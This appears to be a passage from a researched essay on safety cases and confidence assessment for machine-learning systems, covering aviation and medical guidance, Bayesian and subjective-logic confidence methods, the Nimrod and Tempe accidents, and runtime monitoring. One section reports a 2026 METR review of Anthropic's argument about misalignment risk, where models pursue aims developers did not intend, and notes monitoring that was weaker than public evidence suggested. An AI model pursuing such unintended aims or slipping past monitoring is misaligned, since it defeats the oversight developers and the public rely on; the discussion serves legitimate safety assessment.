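The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second version of its machine-learning guidance in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not more independent ones. EASA's main substitute for tracing requirements to code is "learning assurance", a planned sequence of checks on the data, the training and the finished model. EASA also accepts that developers may not be able to understand a model's inner workings well enough. In that case they have to reduce the remaining risk by other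 means, such as monitoring the component or limiting what it can do. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness in aviation.

Thomas and Conrad describe an alternative to a detailed standard. The applicant argues directly that the system has three "overarching properties", set out by Michael Holloway of NASA. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people want. Correctness means that the system does what the specification requires under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the system that the specification doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect.

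Tests on images can support correctness for the runway-finding network in the experiment with three monitors. Intent is harder to argue because part of the specification exists only in the labelled data. To argue innocuity, the applicant would have to show that the network hasn't learned anything harmful in addition to finding runways, which is difficult when nobody can interpret its weights.

### A medical case

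In *A Pattern for Arguing the Assurance of Machine Learning in Medical Diagnosis Systems* (2019), Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues looked for the safety argument implied by the published results of systems that diagnose retinal disease. They concluded that a convincing safety case would have to address further points.

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of two neural networks. The first maps the tissues in a three-dimensional eye scan, and the second uses this map to recommend how urgently the patient should see a specialist. The system made the wrong recommendation for 5.5% of 997 patients, about the same error rate as the best specialists in the study. The implied top claim is that the system refers patients as safely as an expert does.

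The test supports this claim for one type of scanner. On images from a second type, the system was wrong for 46.6% of patients. The researchers then retrained only the first network on scans from the second type, and the error rate fell to 3.4% (4 of 116 patients). With so few patients, the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%.

Splitting the system into two networks makes the argument easier to check. A doctor can look at the tissue map and see whether it is right, and the researchers could tell which network had failed. But an error rate for referrals counts a delay in urgent treatment the same as an unnecessary appointment. Someone with clinical knowledge has to decide how much worse the delay is, and whether the patients in the test resemble those at another hospital.

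Medical regulation leaves room for such decisions. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets no maximum failure rate. Manufacturers define which risks are acceptable and, where necessary, weigh the remaining risk against the medical benefit. A railway can't easily make this argument, because the person on the track gets no benefit from the train. In the United States, manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This resembles the reference-system method in railway law.

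In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, asking manufacturers to describe their data and to report performance for relevant groups of patients as well as overall. Such a breakdown would have exposed the problem with SMIRK's road worker. In December 2024, the agency had published final guidance that lets manufacturers obtain advance approval for planned changes to a model.

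### General-purpose models

All these components have a defined task, whereas general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents, can attempt almost anything a user asks. In 2026, researchers and developers were still working out how much of the engineering practice applies to general-purpose models.

Some parts of conventional safety cases carry over easily to machine-learning components. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) builds a case for SimLingo, a driving model that also responds to instructions in ordinary language. It starts with a conventional hazard analysis and presents the argument in the usual goal structure. It then adds patterns for the new risk from instructions, one arguing that the model rejects unsuitable instructions and another that it accepts adequate ones. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026)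 likewise draws on earlier engineering work, including the chassis-control case and the York process.

It is harder to say what evidence could support a claim about a model with no fixed task. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists several kinds of argument. Developers can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to cause one even though it could.

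In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an argument of this sort from the developer Anthropic. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples withheld from the public version, which led it to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

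An argument from limited capability resembles running a train only on a fenced line, since both restrict the harm that a failure can do. The train's operator can keep the fence for as long as the detector needs it, but developers of general-purpose models are trying to make each new model more capable, so they will need other evidence once this argument no longer holds. It is also unclear what they would count. Engineers can count the obstacles that a train meets and those its detector misses, but nobody has an agreed list of the situations in which a general-purpose model could cause a catastrophe, or knows how often they will occur.

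## Whether confidence in an argument can be measured or judged reliably

METR gave its verdict on Anthropic's argument as a best guess. An assessor of the train's safety case also has to decide how far to trust its conclusion, after reading many claims that each look fairly convincing. Hawkins and colleagues proposed a confidence argument, which gives reasons for trust in words. Since the 1990s, other researchers have tried to express trust as a number and to calculate trust in the top claim from trust in the evidence.

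### Ten claims at 95%

Suppose the train's safety case needs ten claims to be true, such as that the labels are accurate and that the images represent the line. An assessor is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If an argument depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, there is a 40% chance that at least one is false. To be 95% confident in all ten together, the assessor would need about 99.5% confidence in each. Real safety cases are longer, and Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, mention an industrial one with about 500 nodes. If 500 independent claims all had to be true, the assessor would need about 99.99% confidence in each to reach the same 95% overall, and it is hard to imagine what would justify that much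 confidence in a claim about image quality.

Suppose an argument rests on ten claims, each 95% likely to be true. The claims are unlikely to be independent, since many of them rely on the same images, the same labellers and the same team. The probability that all ten are true is 95% if they are either all true or all false, and 50% if no two can be false at once. Without knowing how the claims depend on each other, the assessor can say only that the probability is between those limits.

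An argument can also include two claims, either of which would be enough to support its conclusion. If the claims are independent and the assessor is 95% confident in each, the chance that both are false is 0.25%. As with the train's two channels, the benefit shrinks quickly if the same mistake can affect both claims.

| How the claims are related | Probability that the argument holds |
|---|---|
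| All ten needed, no two can be false at once | 50% |
| All ten needed, independent | 60% |
| All ten needed, with a 4% chance of one shared fault that makes them all false | 86% |
| All ten needed, stand or fall together | 95% |
| Each of the ten has a backup that is false half the time when the original is false | 78% |
| Each of the ten has an independent backup, also at 95% | 97.5% |

Even the 60% is not quite the probability that the train is safe, because a safe train can have a safety case with a mistake in it. If $S$ means that all the supporting claims are true and $C$ is the conclusion, then

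$$P(C)=P(S)\,P(C\mid S)+P(\neg S)\,P(C\mid \neg S)$$

where $\neg S$ means that at least one supporting claim is false. If true claims guarantee a safe train, and the train would still be safe half the time when one of them is false, the result rises from 60% to 80%. Someone has to supply that "half", and no test of the detector measures it.

A Bayesian network repeats this kind of calculation throughout an argument. Every claim or piece of evidence becomes a node, and arrows show which nodes depend on which. Engineers enter a probability for each piece of evidence. They also enter a table for every other node, giving its probability for each combination of values of the nodes below it. Software then calculates the probability of the top claim. A claim with ten true-or-false claims below it needs a table of 1,024 rows, so some methods replace the table with a shortcut such as a weighted average.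 The calculation treats nodes as independent where there is no arrow.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. Belief functions, which come from the work of the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, keep these situations apart. The assessor divides a total of 1 between belief that a claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. Subjective logic uses the same division and adds a rule for turning observations into an opinion. With $r$ observations for a claim and $s$ against it, the usual version is

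$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Suppose an auditor checks batches of the train's image labels. If 9 batches out of 10 are in order, belief in the labelling is 0.75, disbelief is 0.08 and uncertainty is 0.17. If 90 out of 100 are in order, the proportion is the same, but belief rises to 0.88 and uncertainty falls to 0.02.

To get a single probability from an opinion, the assessor adds part of the uncertainty to the belief:

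$$P=b+a\,u$$

The base rate $a$ is the probability that the claim would have without any evidence, and analysts often set it at one half. In the earlier example of ten independent claims, each with a belief of 0.95, the probability that all ten are true is 60% if the remaining 0.05 is disbelief. If the remainder is uncertainty, a base rate of one half makes each claim 97.5% probable and raises the combined probability to 78%. The same base rate gives a safety claim that nobody has examined an even chance of being true, which seems generous for a claim such as "the list of obstacles is complete".

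### A test of twelve methods

Calculations of confidence in an argument can be mathematically respectable and still give wrong answers. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve published methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or close relatives, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each method's worked example, to be sure that they understood it, and succeeded for ten. They then changed the examples to look for results that no sensible engineer would accept, and found some for nine of the ten methods.

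In six methods, good evidence for some claims can hide missing or bad evidence. Graydon and Holloway showed this with a belief-function method designed by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues. They extended its example to 21 hazards, each with its own evidence, and then gave the evidence for one hazard very bad scores of 0.05 for sufficiency and 0.90 for insufficiency.

| Version of the argument | Sufficiency of the top claim | Insufficiency | Uncertainty |
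|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, good evidence for all | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 21 hazards, very bad evidence for one | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| The same system and evidence, with 19 of the other hazards merged into one | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

The method accepts the argument in the second row, although it has almost completely failed for one hazard. If the train's safety case had 20 good branches and one showing that the detector overlooks people lying on the track, a score like this would make the failure very easy to miss. In the third row, whether the argument passes depends on how finely engineers divide up the hazards, which is largely a matter of taste. Three of the twelve methods had this problem.

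Other results were specific to one method. Graydon and Holloway tested a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues (not the group that studied scenario-based testing). When they lowered the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Another method uses a questionnaire to judge how trustworthy a list of hazards is. The questionnaire includes questions about whether someone independent checked the list and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Two engineers could therefore earn the highest score even if that information showed a long history of incompetence.

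Graydon and Holloway reused the original weights wherever they could, because the papers gave little other guidance on choosing them. This weakens the objection that a good analyst would have chosen other weights, though a defender could also object that these inputs are extreme. The counterexamples don't show whether a flawed method might still beat unaided judgement on average. Only an experiment could settle that, and Graydon and Holloway found just one that came close.

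In that experiment, Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski asked 31 master's students to judge steps in an argument on a five-point scale. When students judged the same step again, their two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the kind of step. The method's answers differed from the students' by 0.7 to 1.1 points, so it predicted their opinions almost as well as their own earlier answers did. But Cyra and Górski had used the same students' answers to set up the method, and nobody knew whether the students' judgments were correct.

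Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone recommends them for deciding whether to put a critical system into service. They suggested checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. Repeatability alone would prove little, since a method that rated every argument "medium" would be perfectly repeatable. Accident records would be much better evidence, but accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

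### Newer methods

Checking an argument's logic before calculating confidence is one way to keep an average from hiding a failed branch. Bloomfield and Rushby attach probabilities only to arguments that are already logically sound, so an argument that fails for one hazard would be excluded. They see these probabilities as useful mainly for less critical systems and for weighing the doubts that remain. The probabilities for the remaining claims still depend on someone's judgement.

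In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) classify claims as true, false or uncertain instead of assigning numerical confidence. A claim counts as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, which requires consistent and representative evidence, an uncontroversial interpretation, a trusted source and a recognised method. Every step in the argument also needs a justification. If the justification is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain, however good the supporting evidence is.

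Hafver and colleagues give the example of a learned tool that finds cracks in photographs, which its makers want to show is as good as an expert who inspects the structure up close. The tool found as many cracks in the test images as experts did, and Hafver and colleagues treat the knowledge behind this result as strong. But nobody has ruled out that experts might find more cracks on the real structure than in photographs of it, so the top claim is uncertain. A weighted average could easily have hidden this doubt because the test result was good.

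Hafver and colleagues say that nobody should accept an argument with any uncertainty left in it, although engineers may treat a doubtful claim as an assumption if someone can enforce it or detect when it stops being true. The train's makers could do this for the camera's image quality. Doubt would remain about whether their list of obstacles is complete, because nobody can enforce completeness or be sure of noticing a missing obstacle. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases.

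*Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet, 2024) offers both kinds of method. In the numerical version, a procedure converts experts' opinions into numbers, which belief functions then propagate to the top claim. Diemert and colleagues count four numbers for each piece of evidence and three for each claim above it, so an argument with 500 nodes could need between 1,500 and 2,000 numbers.

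The alternative is purely qualitative and uses a theory of "qualitative capacities", which replaces the numbers with grades on an ordered scale. Calculations on such a scale usually take the lowest or highest grade instead of multiplying. If a conclusion needs ten claims and takes the grade of the weakest, one bad claim lowers the conclusion's grade, however good the others are. The drawback is that doubts no longer accumulate. If every claim has "very high" confidence, so does the conclusion, whether it needs ten claims or a thousand.

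The most recent numerical proposal, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), tries to cover a whole argument with one set of rules. It gives every claim, assumption and piece of evidence an opinion in subjective logic, and combines these opinions using separate calculations for claims that are all needed, for alternatives, and for several sources that support the same claim. Each link in the diagram also has its own opinions about whether the conclusion holds if the premise is true and if it is false, so a weak inference lowers the result even when the evidence is perfect.

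In one small example, the system has two hazards, and belief in each link of the argument is 0.95 when its premise is true. With perfect evidence, belief in the top claim is 0.86, and the remaining 0.14 is uncertainty from the links. With beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in the three pieces of evidence, belief in the top claim falls to 0.74, with 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. The weakest piece lowers belief in the top claim only slightly because it supports one of two alternative safety measures.

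This makes it easier to find the step that causes the most doubt and to see what changes when new evidence arrives. The 0.95 is only an illustration, though, and Herd and colleagues largely leave how to obtain such figures to other work. They also acknowledge that their rules for combining claims assume independent evidence, and that this assumption is often false, for example when several measurements come from the same data set or model. Measurements of a learned detector normally share a source in this way.

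### What practitioners do

Diemert and colleagues asked people who work on safety cases how they decide whether to believe one. They emailed 29 people from their own professional networks and interviewed 19. The interviewees had an average of 16 years of experience in the field. Thirteen were in North America, and nine had worked on safety cases for cars.

All 19 participants relied on review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve used defeaters, and nine used checklists from standards or their own experience. Five described a stricter kind of review, in which the reviewer checks at each step of the argument whether the claims below support the claim above. One participant felt that the field relies too much on review.

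Only two participants had used a numerical method for measuring confidence in an argument on a real system, while 13 knew of such methods but had never used one. Thirteen also had a negative opinion of them. They saw no evidence that the methods work, and some felt that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people tend to trust numbers. One imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86% confident the system wouldn't harm anyone, and then having to prove the 86%. Others worried that two analysts would enter different figures, with no way of telling whose were better. Ten found the results hard to interpret, since it isn't clear whether a result of 0.82, for example, is high enough, or whether 0.87 would be.

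These objections are reasonable, but most of the critics had never applied the methods to real work. Of the two who had, one was positive and the other gave no clear opinion.

The interviews also can't show how common any of these views are. Diemert and colleagues chose people they could reach, who may know each other, read the same papers and share the same dislikes. Even if the 19 had been a random sample, 13 negative opinions would be compatible with anywhere from about 43% to 87% of all practitioners sharing that opinion. The questions were mostly open, so someone who didn't mention checklists may still use them. The study left out engineers who assure dangerous systems without writing this kind of argument. Most importantly, it recorded only people's practices and their opinions of them. Seventeen of the 19 said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, but nobody checked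 whether their assessments were correct.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of judgement in a safety case involved an aircraft without machine learning. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

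The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review found that the safety case was undermined from the start by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case left 40% of the risks open or without proper safeguards, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. They did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel lines ran close to hot pipes. The crews and engineers who worked with the Nimrod had no part in writing the case, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation.

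Haddon-Cave found similar weaknesses in other military safety cases. Auditors tended to check compliance with the process rather than the safety of the aircraft. He also warns that goal structures can become self-fulfilling, because the diagram starts from the claim that the system is safe and the author then looks for ways to support it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and believe evidence for what one already thinks. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says research has shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

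Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the most prominent critic of safety cases. Hawkins lists confirmation bias first among the problems Leveson identifies, and notes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. In a 2020 paper listed in *Nancy's White Papers*, Leveson also criticises the effort people put into assuring a system's safety after they have finished designing it. By then, a team that finds a serious problem has strong reasons to explain it away, because fixing it would mean redesigning the system. The train's makers would face the same temptation if they discovered in the final test that their detector misses people in work clothes.

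Her criticism extends to the people who judge the case. In a 2014 mailing-list debate, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae reported her view that regulators who read a safety argument slip into its authors' way of thinking when they should challenge it. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft didn't then have the same bias. Another message on the list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports no systematic difference between assessors who work with safety cases and those who don't, but neither side offered measurements.

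Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the people who operate the equipment help write them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, note that supporters have justified safety cases with theory and with plausible, common-sense arguments. Neither shows how well safety cases work in practice, or whether the alternatives work better.

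The Nimrod case is a single example, and investigators examined it because it ended in disaster, so it can't show how often safety cases fail in this way. It also gives little support for numerical scores. Safety-case writers who were sure the aircraft was safe would probably have entered high probabilities, and the resulting score would have reflected the confidence they already had.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

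If people naturally look for support for an argument, one remedy is to make them look for objections. The authors or a separate team write these objections, called defeaters, into the argument and must answer each one with evidence, a change to the system or a reason for accepting the doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to keep the defeaters and the answers on record so that reviewers can see which doubts the team has considered.

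A participant in Diemert and colleagues' study had already produced a safety case for each release of a product when the team first tried this method. The team found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, and about 12 of them were hard to fix. The result is striking, but it comes from one person's recollection, and a fresh look by any other method might have found some of the same problems.

Participants also described difficulties. There is no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters. Some teams remove defeaters once they have answered them, because an outsider might mistake a long list of old doubts for a sign of a bad system. An author can often turn a claim into a defeater just by rewording it. For example, "the labels are accurate" becomes "the labels may be inaccurate", and the team can then answer that doubt with evidence it already had.

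John Goodenough and colleagues proposed reporting confidence as the number of defeaters (doubts about the argument) resolved out of the number identified. If a train's makers list 20 doubts and resolve 18, they report 18 out of 20. This doesn't mean that the case is 90% likely to be right. If the team adds 20 trivial doubts and resolves them all, the score improves to 38 out of 40, although the two open doubts, perhaps about snow and people lying down, are as serious as before. A team that finds five more real problems gets a worse score until it has solved them. The count is useful for tracking unfinished work, but it can't be compared between two safety cases.

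Researchers also disagree about whether answering a doubt should increase confidence in an argument. Some think it only restores the confidence the argument had before anyone raised the doubt. Others think an argument that has survived serious attempts to defeat it deserves more trust than one that nobody has attacked. The second view is persuasive only if the attempts were serious, which can't be judged from the number of answered doubts.

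Independent review is the other common remedy, and the Nimrod's safety case had that too. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract from the Nimrod review published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. An outside reviewer who also believes the aircraft is safe adds little protection.

### Whether reviewers find the same flaws

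The obvious way to test reviewers is to plant known flaws in a safety case and count how many they find, but there seems to be no well-known experiment that does this. The closest evidence comes from Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Two of them separately read three real safety cases, marked all the faulty reasoning they saw, and then compared their findings.

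| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Different fallacies in total | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Storing radioactive waste in clay | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last row has a total of 2 because the reviewers later agreed that one of the three was valid reasoning.

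The overlap in the first case is even smaller than the four shared findings suggest. All four were of one type, evidence that didn't support the claim above it, and nearly all the examples of that type came from a single inference that the argument used repeatedly. Reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few times. None of the 13 other fallacies in that case appeared on both lists. Both reviewers complained of ambiguous language, but in different places.

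The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough idea of how much both missed. In the airspace case, reviewer A found 4 of reviewer B's 8 fallacies, or half. If A also found half of all the fallacies, there were about 20, and the two together overlooked about 6. This assumes that every fallacy was equally easy to spot. If some were hard for everyone, the true number is higher.

Greenwell and colleagues did not set out to measure agreement, and two reviewers are too few to generalize from. The reviewers also judged only the form of the arguments, mostly from diagrams, and had no expert knowledge of air traffic or waste storage. Experts in those fields might agree more, or they might find different problems.

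Discussion can create agreement quickly, which is a reason to record opinions beforehand. When Diemert and colleagues analysed their interviews, two analysts labelled each passage separately and agreed on 57% of the detailed labels. After discussing them, they agreed on 97%. The discussion may well have improved the labels, but the higher agreement doesn't show that it did. If an assessment panel reports only its final consensus on the train, readers can't tell how much its members disagreed at first.

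An experiment with planted flaws would not be hard to set up. If a review process found all 29 planted serious flaws, researchers could be 95% confident, by the zero-failure rule, that it misses fewer than 10% of similar flaws. The planted flaws would have to resemble the ones real authors overlook, such as a missing kind of obstacle or a test set that the developers had already used. Researchers would also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer who objected to every step would find all 29 flaws too.

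## What operation adds and how the argument is revised

Researchers can only plant flaws they know about in a safety case, so such experiments can't show whether reviewers would notice an obstacle nobody has thought of. Tests of the train have the same limitation, because its makers stage encounters from a list of known conditions and obstacles. According to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, during development makers may have only qualitative arguments that they have overlooked nothing important. Numbers relevant to this claim, such as accident rates, become available only in operation.

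Obstacles encountered on the railway in service can be used to estimate how often unlisted ones occur. If 299 encounters include none outside the list, the zero-failure rule supports a claim that fewer than 1% of encounters involve an unlisted obstacle. If unlisted kinds appear, a more useful estimate is one devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of encounters. The result approximates the chance that the next obstacle will be of a kind never seen before. With 6 such kinds in 300 encounters, that chance is about 2%. Both estimates hold only while the line, the seasons and people's habits stay the same.

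### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk, and the car's safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she was moving into the car's path.

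This accident would have refuted the claim that the requirements were complete, but not the claim that the sensors can detect a person in time. The description of what the car might meet left out a common kind of pedestrian. Tests based on that description would have left out the same kind of pedestrian, so even a high score would not have revealed the omission. The accident would also have refuted an assumption about the rest of the system, that the safety driver would step in when the software failed.

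One death is weak evidence about whether a failure rate is below its limit, but a single case can disprove a claim that a list is complete. This omission was foreseeable, since people cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and an outside reviewer could have asked about it before the car went on the road.

### Restricted release

Burton and Herd propose starting with restricted use and loosening the restrictions later. This works only if the operator knows what to watch for. The train's operator could start by running only on a fenced line in daylight and, before the first journey, write down which results would lead it to tighten the restrictions again. The table gives examples, with figures from the earlier calculations for the train.

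| Assumption in the safety case | What the operator records | Result that should narrow the use |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases make up 1% of encounters | Light, weather and visibility at each encounter | A share approaching 3.6%, where the detector reaches its limit |
| A train meets one hazardous obstacle in 10,000 hours | Obstacles per hour | Twice as many, which would double the rate of missed obstacles |
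| The fence keeps people off the track | Sightings by cameras and track workers | More people than the safety case assumed |
| The list of obstacles is complete | Everything found on the track | An unlisted kind that the detector misses |

Setting these limits in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. After such a result, Burton and Herd would keep the train restricted or out of service until its makers have a convincing argument that includes the new knowledge.

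Widening the detector's use is harder to justify than narrowing it, because a year of good results in daylight provides very little evidence about how it performs at night. One solution is shadow mode, in which the detector runs and the team records its output while a driver still controls the train. The railway can then collect evidence from night journeys before relying on the detector at night. However, an obstacle that both the driver and the detector miss may never enter the records.

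### A separate estimate for each situation

An overall failure rate can hide the one condition in which the detector is dangerous. The method in *CUBICS* therefore keeps a separate estimate for each situation:

1. Engineers choose conditions that affect the component, such as rain, wind and time of day, and divide the operational design domain into their combinations. Three conditions with two values each give eight situations.
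2. For each situation, they record belief, disbelief and uncertainty about whether the component does what it should, using subjective logic.
3. Each success or failure in shadow mode updates the estimate for the situation in which it occurred. If the software is only 80% sure that it was raining, it adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy situation and 0.2 to the dry one.
4. The method weights the situations by how often they occur and combines them into an overall estimate.

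In a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles, the researchers gave each of eight situations a known failure rate and started the method with almost no information about these rates. The estimates moved towards the true rates, and those for rare situations stayed the most uncertain, as they should. But the simulation always gave the method the true situation, so it didn't test how well the method shares evidence between situations.

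Dividing each failure among the possible situations by their estimated probabilities leaves out the evidence that the failure itself gives about the situation. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people in clear weather and 20% in fog, and the software estimates a 20% chance of fog. If the detector then misses someone, the chance of fog rises to 83%, but the method still assigns only 0.2 of the miss to fog. Over many such cases, the method would underestimate the miss rate in fog.

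The researchers also tested the method on a current object detector and 10,000 labelled road images. The table shows how often the detector found the people in them.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated chance of finding a person | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
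| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The last row is easy to check by hand. With $r$ people found, $s$ missed and a base rate of one half, the estimate is

$$E=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}=\frac{5+1}{5+17+2}=0.25$$

Suppose the detector finds the next person, and the software is 80% sure that the image shows fog at dawn or dusk. Then $r$ rises to 5.8 and the estimate to $6.8/24.8$, or about 0.27. If the detector misses the person instead, $s$ rises to 17.8 and the estimate falls to about 0.24. The remaining 0.2 of the observation counts towards another situation. If that situation is a clear day, which already has 4,242 observations, its estimate barely changes.

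If the 22 people in fog were independent observations, they would be enough to show that the detector finds fewer than half of the people in those conditions. But several of them may appear in the same image, which would make the evidence weaker. The estimate is also very sensitive to errors in classifying the weather. If the software misclassified 1% of the clear-day observations as fog, the estimate for fog would double to about 0.51. The researchers tested such errors and found that they made the situations look more alike but did not change their order of risk.

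The paper lists other limits of the method. It never discounts old observations, so the estimate can become overconfident if the component's performance changes. It treats every miss as equally serious, whether the person is in front of the car or far away. It also assumes the situations cover everything that can happen, so it can't reveal a condition nobody included.

For the train, the main difficulty would be the time needed to collect enough encounters with obstacles. If 100 trains each ran for 5,000 hours a year and met one hazardous obstacle per 10,000 hours, there would be 50 encounters a year. If 2% of those, or one a year, happened in fog at dusk, the railway would need about three centuries to collect 299 of them. People on station platforms would provide far more observations, but the makers would then have to argue that a person standing on a platform looks enough like a person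 lying on the track.

### Revising confidence while the system runs

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) revise confidence in a particular claim of the safety case within seconds. They use safety performance indicators, which come from UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. Engineers attach each indicator, a measurement with a threshold, to a claim, and crossing the threshold counts as evidence against that claim.

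Herd and Heinemann's example is a network that detects traffic cones in a driving simulator. In tests before use, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66%. This gives a belief of 0.956, with almost no uncertainty, in the claim that the network performs well enough. They then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test data may have flaws.

In use, the monitor checks every frame and records a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After ten frames, it turns the counts into an opinion and updates the claim in two steps. It first adds the new evidence to the old, which reduces uncertainty. It then applies a penalty for violations, moving some belief directly to disbelief.

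The paper describes the penalty in words, as proportional to the belief that a violation has occurred. A simple version shows its effect. Suppose the claim rests on 88 good observations and 10 bad ones, so belief is $88/100$, or 0.88. If the next ten frames include two violations, the totals become 96 good and 12 bad, and belief before the penalty is $96/110$, or 0.87, which is barely lower. The ten frames alone give a disbelief of $2/12$, so the penalty moves a sixth of the belief to disbelief. Belief falls to 0.73, as if 16 earlier successes had become failures. It then takes 140 frames without a violation to return to 0.88.

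Herd and Heinemann chose this behaviour because they want a quick warning more than an exact probability. After a penalty, the number no longer estimates how often the network fails, so it works better as an alarm, and engineers shouldn't use it to calculate overall risk. Herd and Heinemann suggest reacting only if confidence stays low for a minimum period, to keep a system from switching back and forth.

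In the simulated drives, confidence fell when violations accumulated and rose when there were none. After a short drive at night, considerable uncertainty remained. However, the monitor counts a frame with no cones in range as a success, so an empty road increases confidence in the cone detector. The contract for the train avoids this mistake by counting only encounters with obstacles. The tests before deployment count individual cones, while the monitor counts frames and accepts a frame in which the network misses 40% of the cones. Adding the two sets of counts mixes different kinds of evidence.

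The larger problem is that the simulator provides the position of every cone. On a real road, the system needs the network because it lacks that information, so it can't tell which cones the network has missed. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance avoid this problem by calculating confidence from the observed weather and light, using a Bayesian network that engineers build in advance. Their method can respond to fog before anything goes wrong, but it depends on the engineers' having judged the effect of fog correctly.

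Evidence from real use is still scarce. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations monitor and audit machine learning after release. Many of the studies propose designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluate them in realistic conditions or over long periods.

### What robotaxi fleets show

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about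 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

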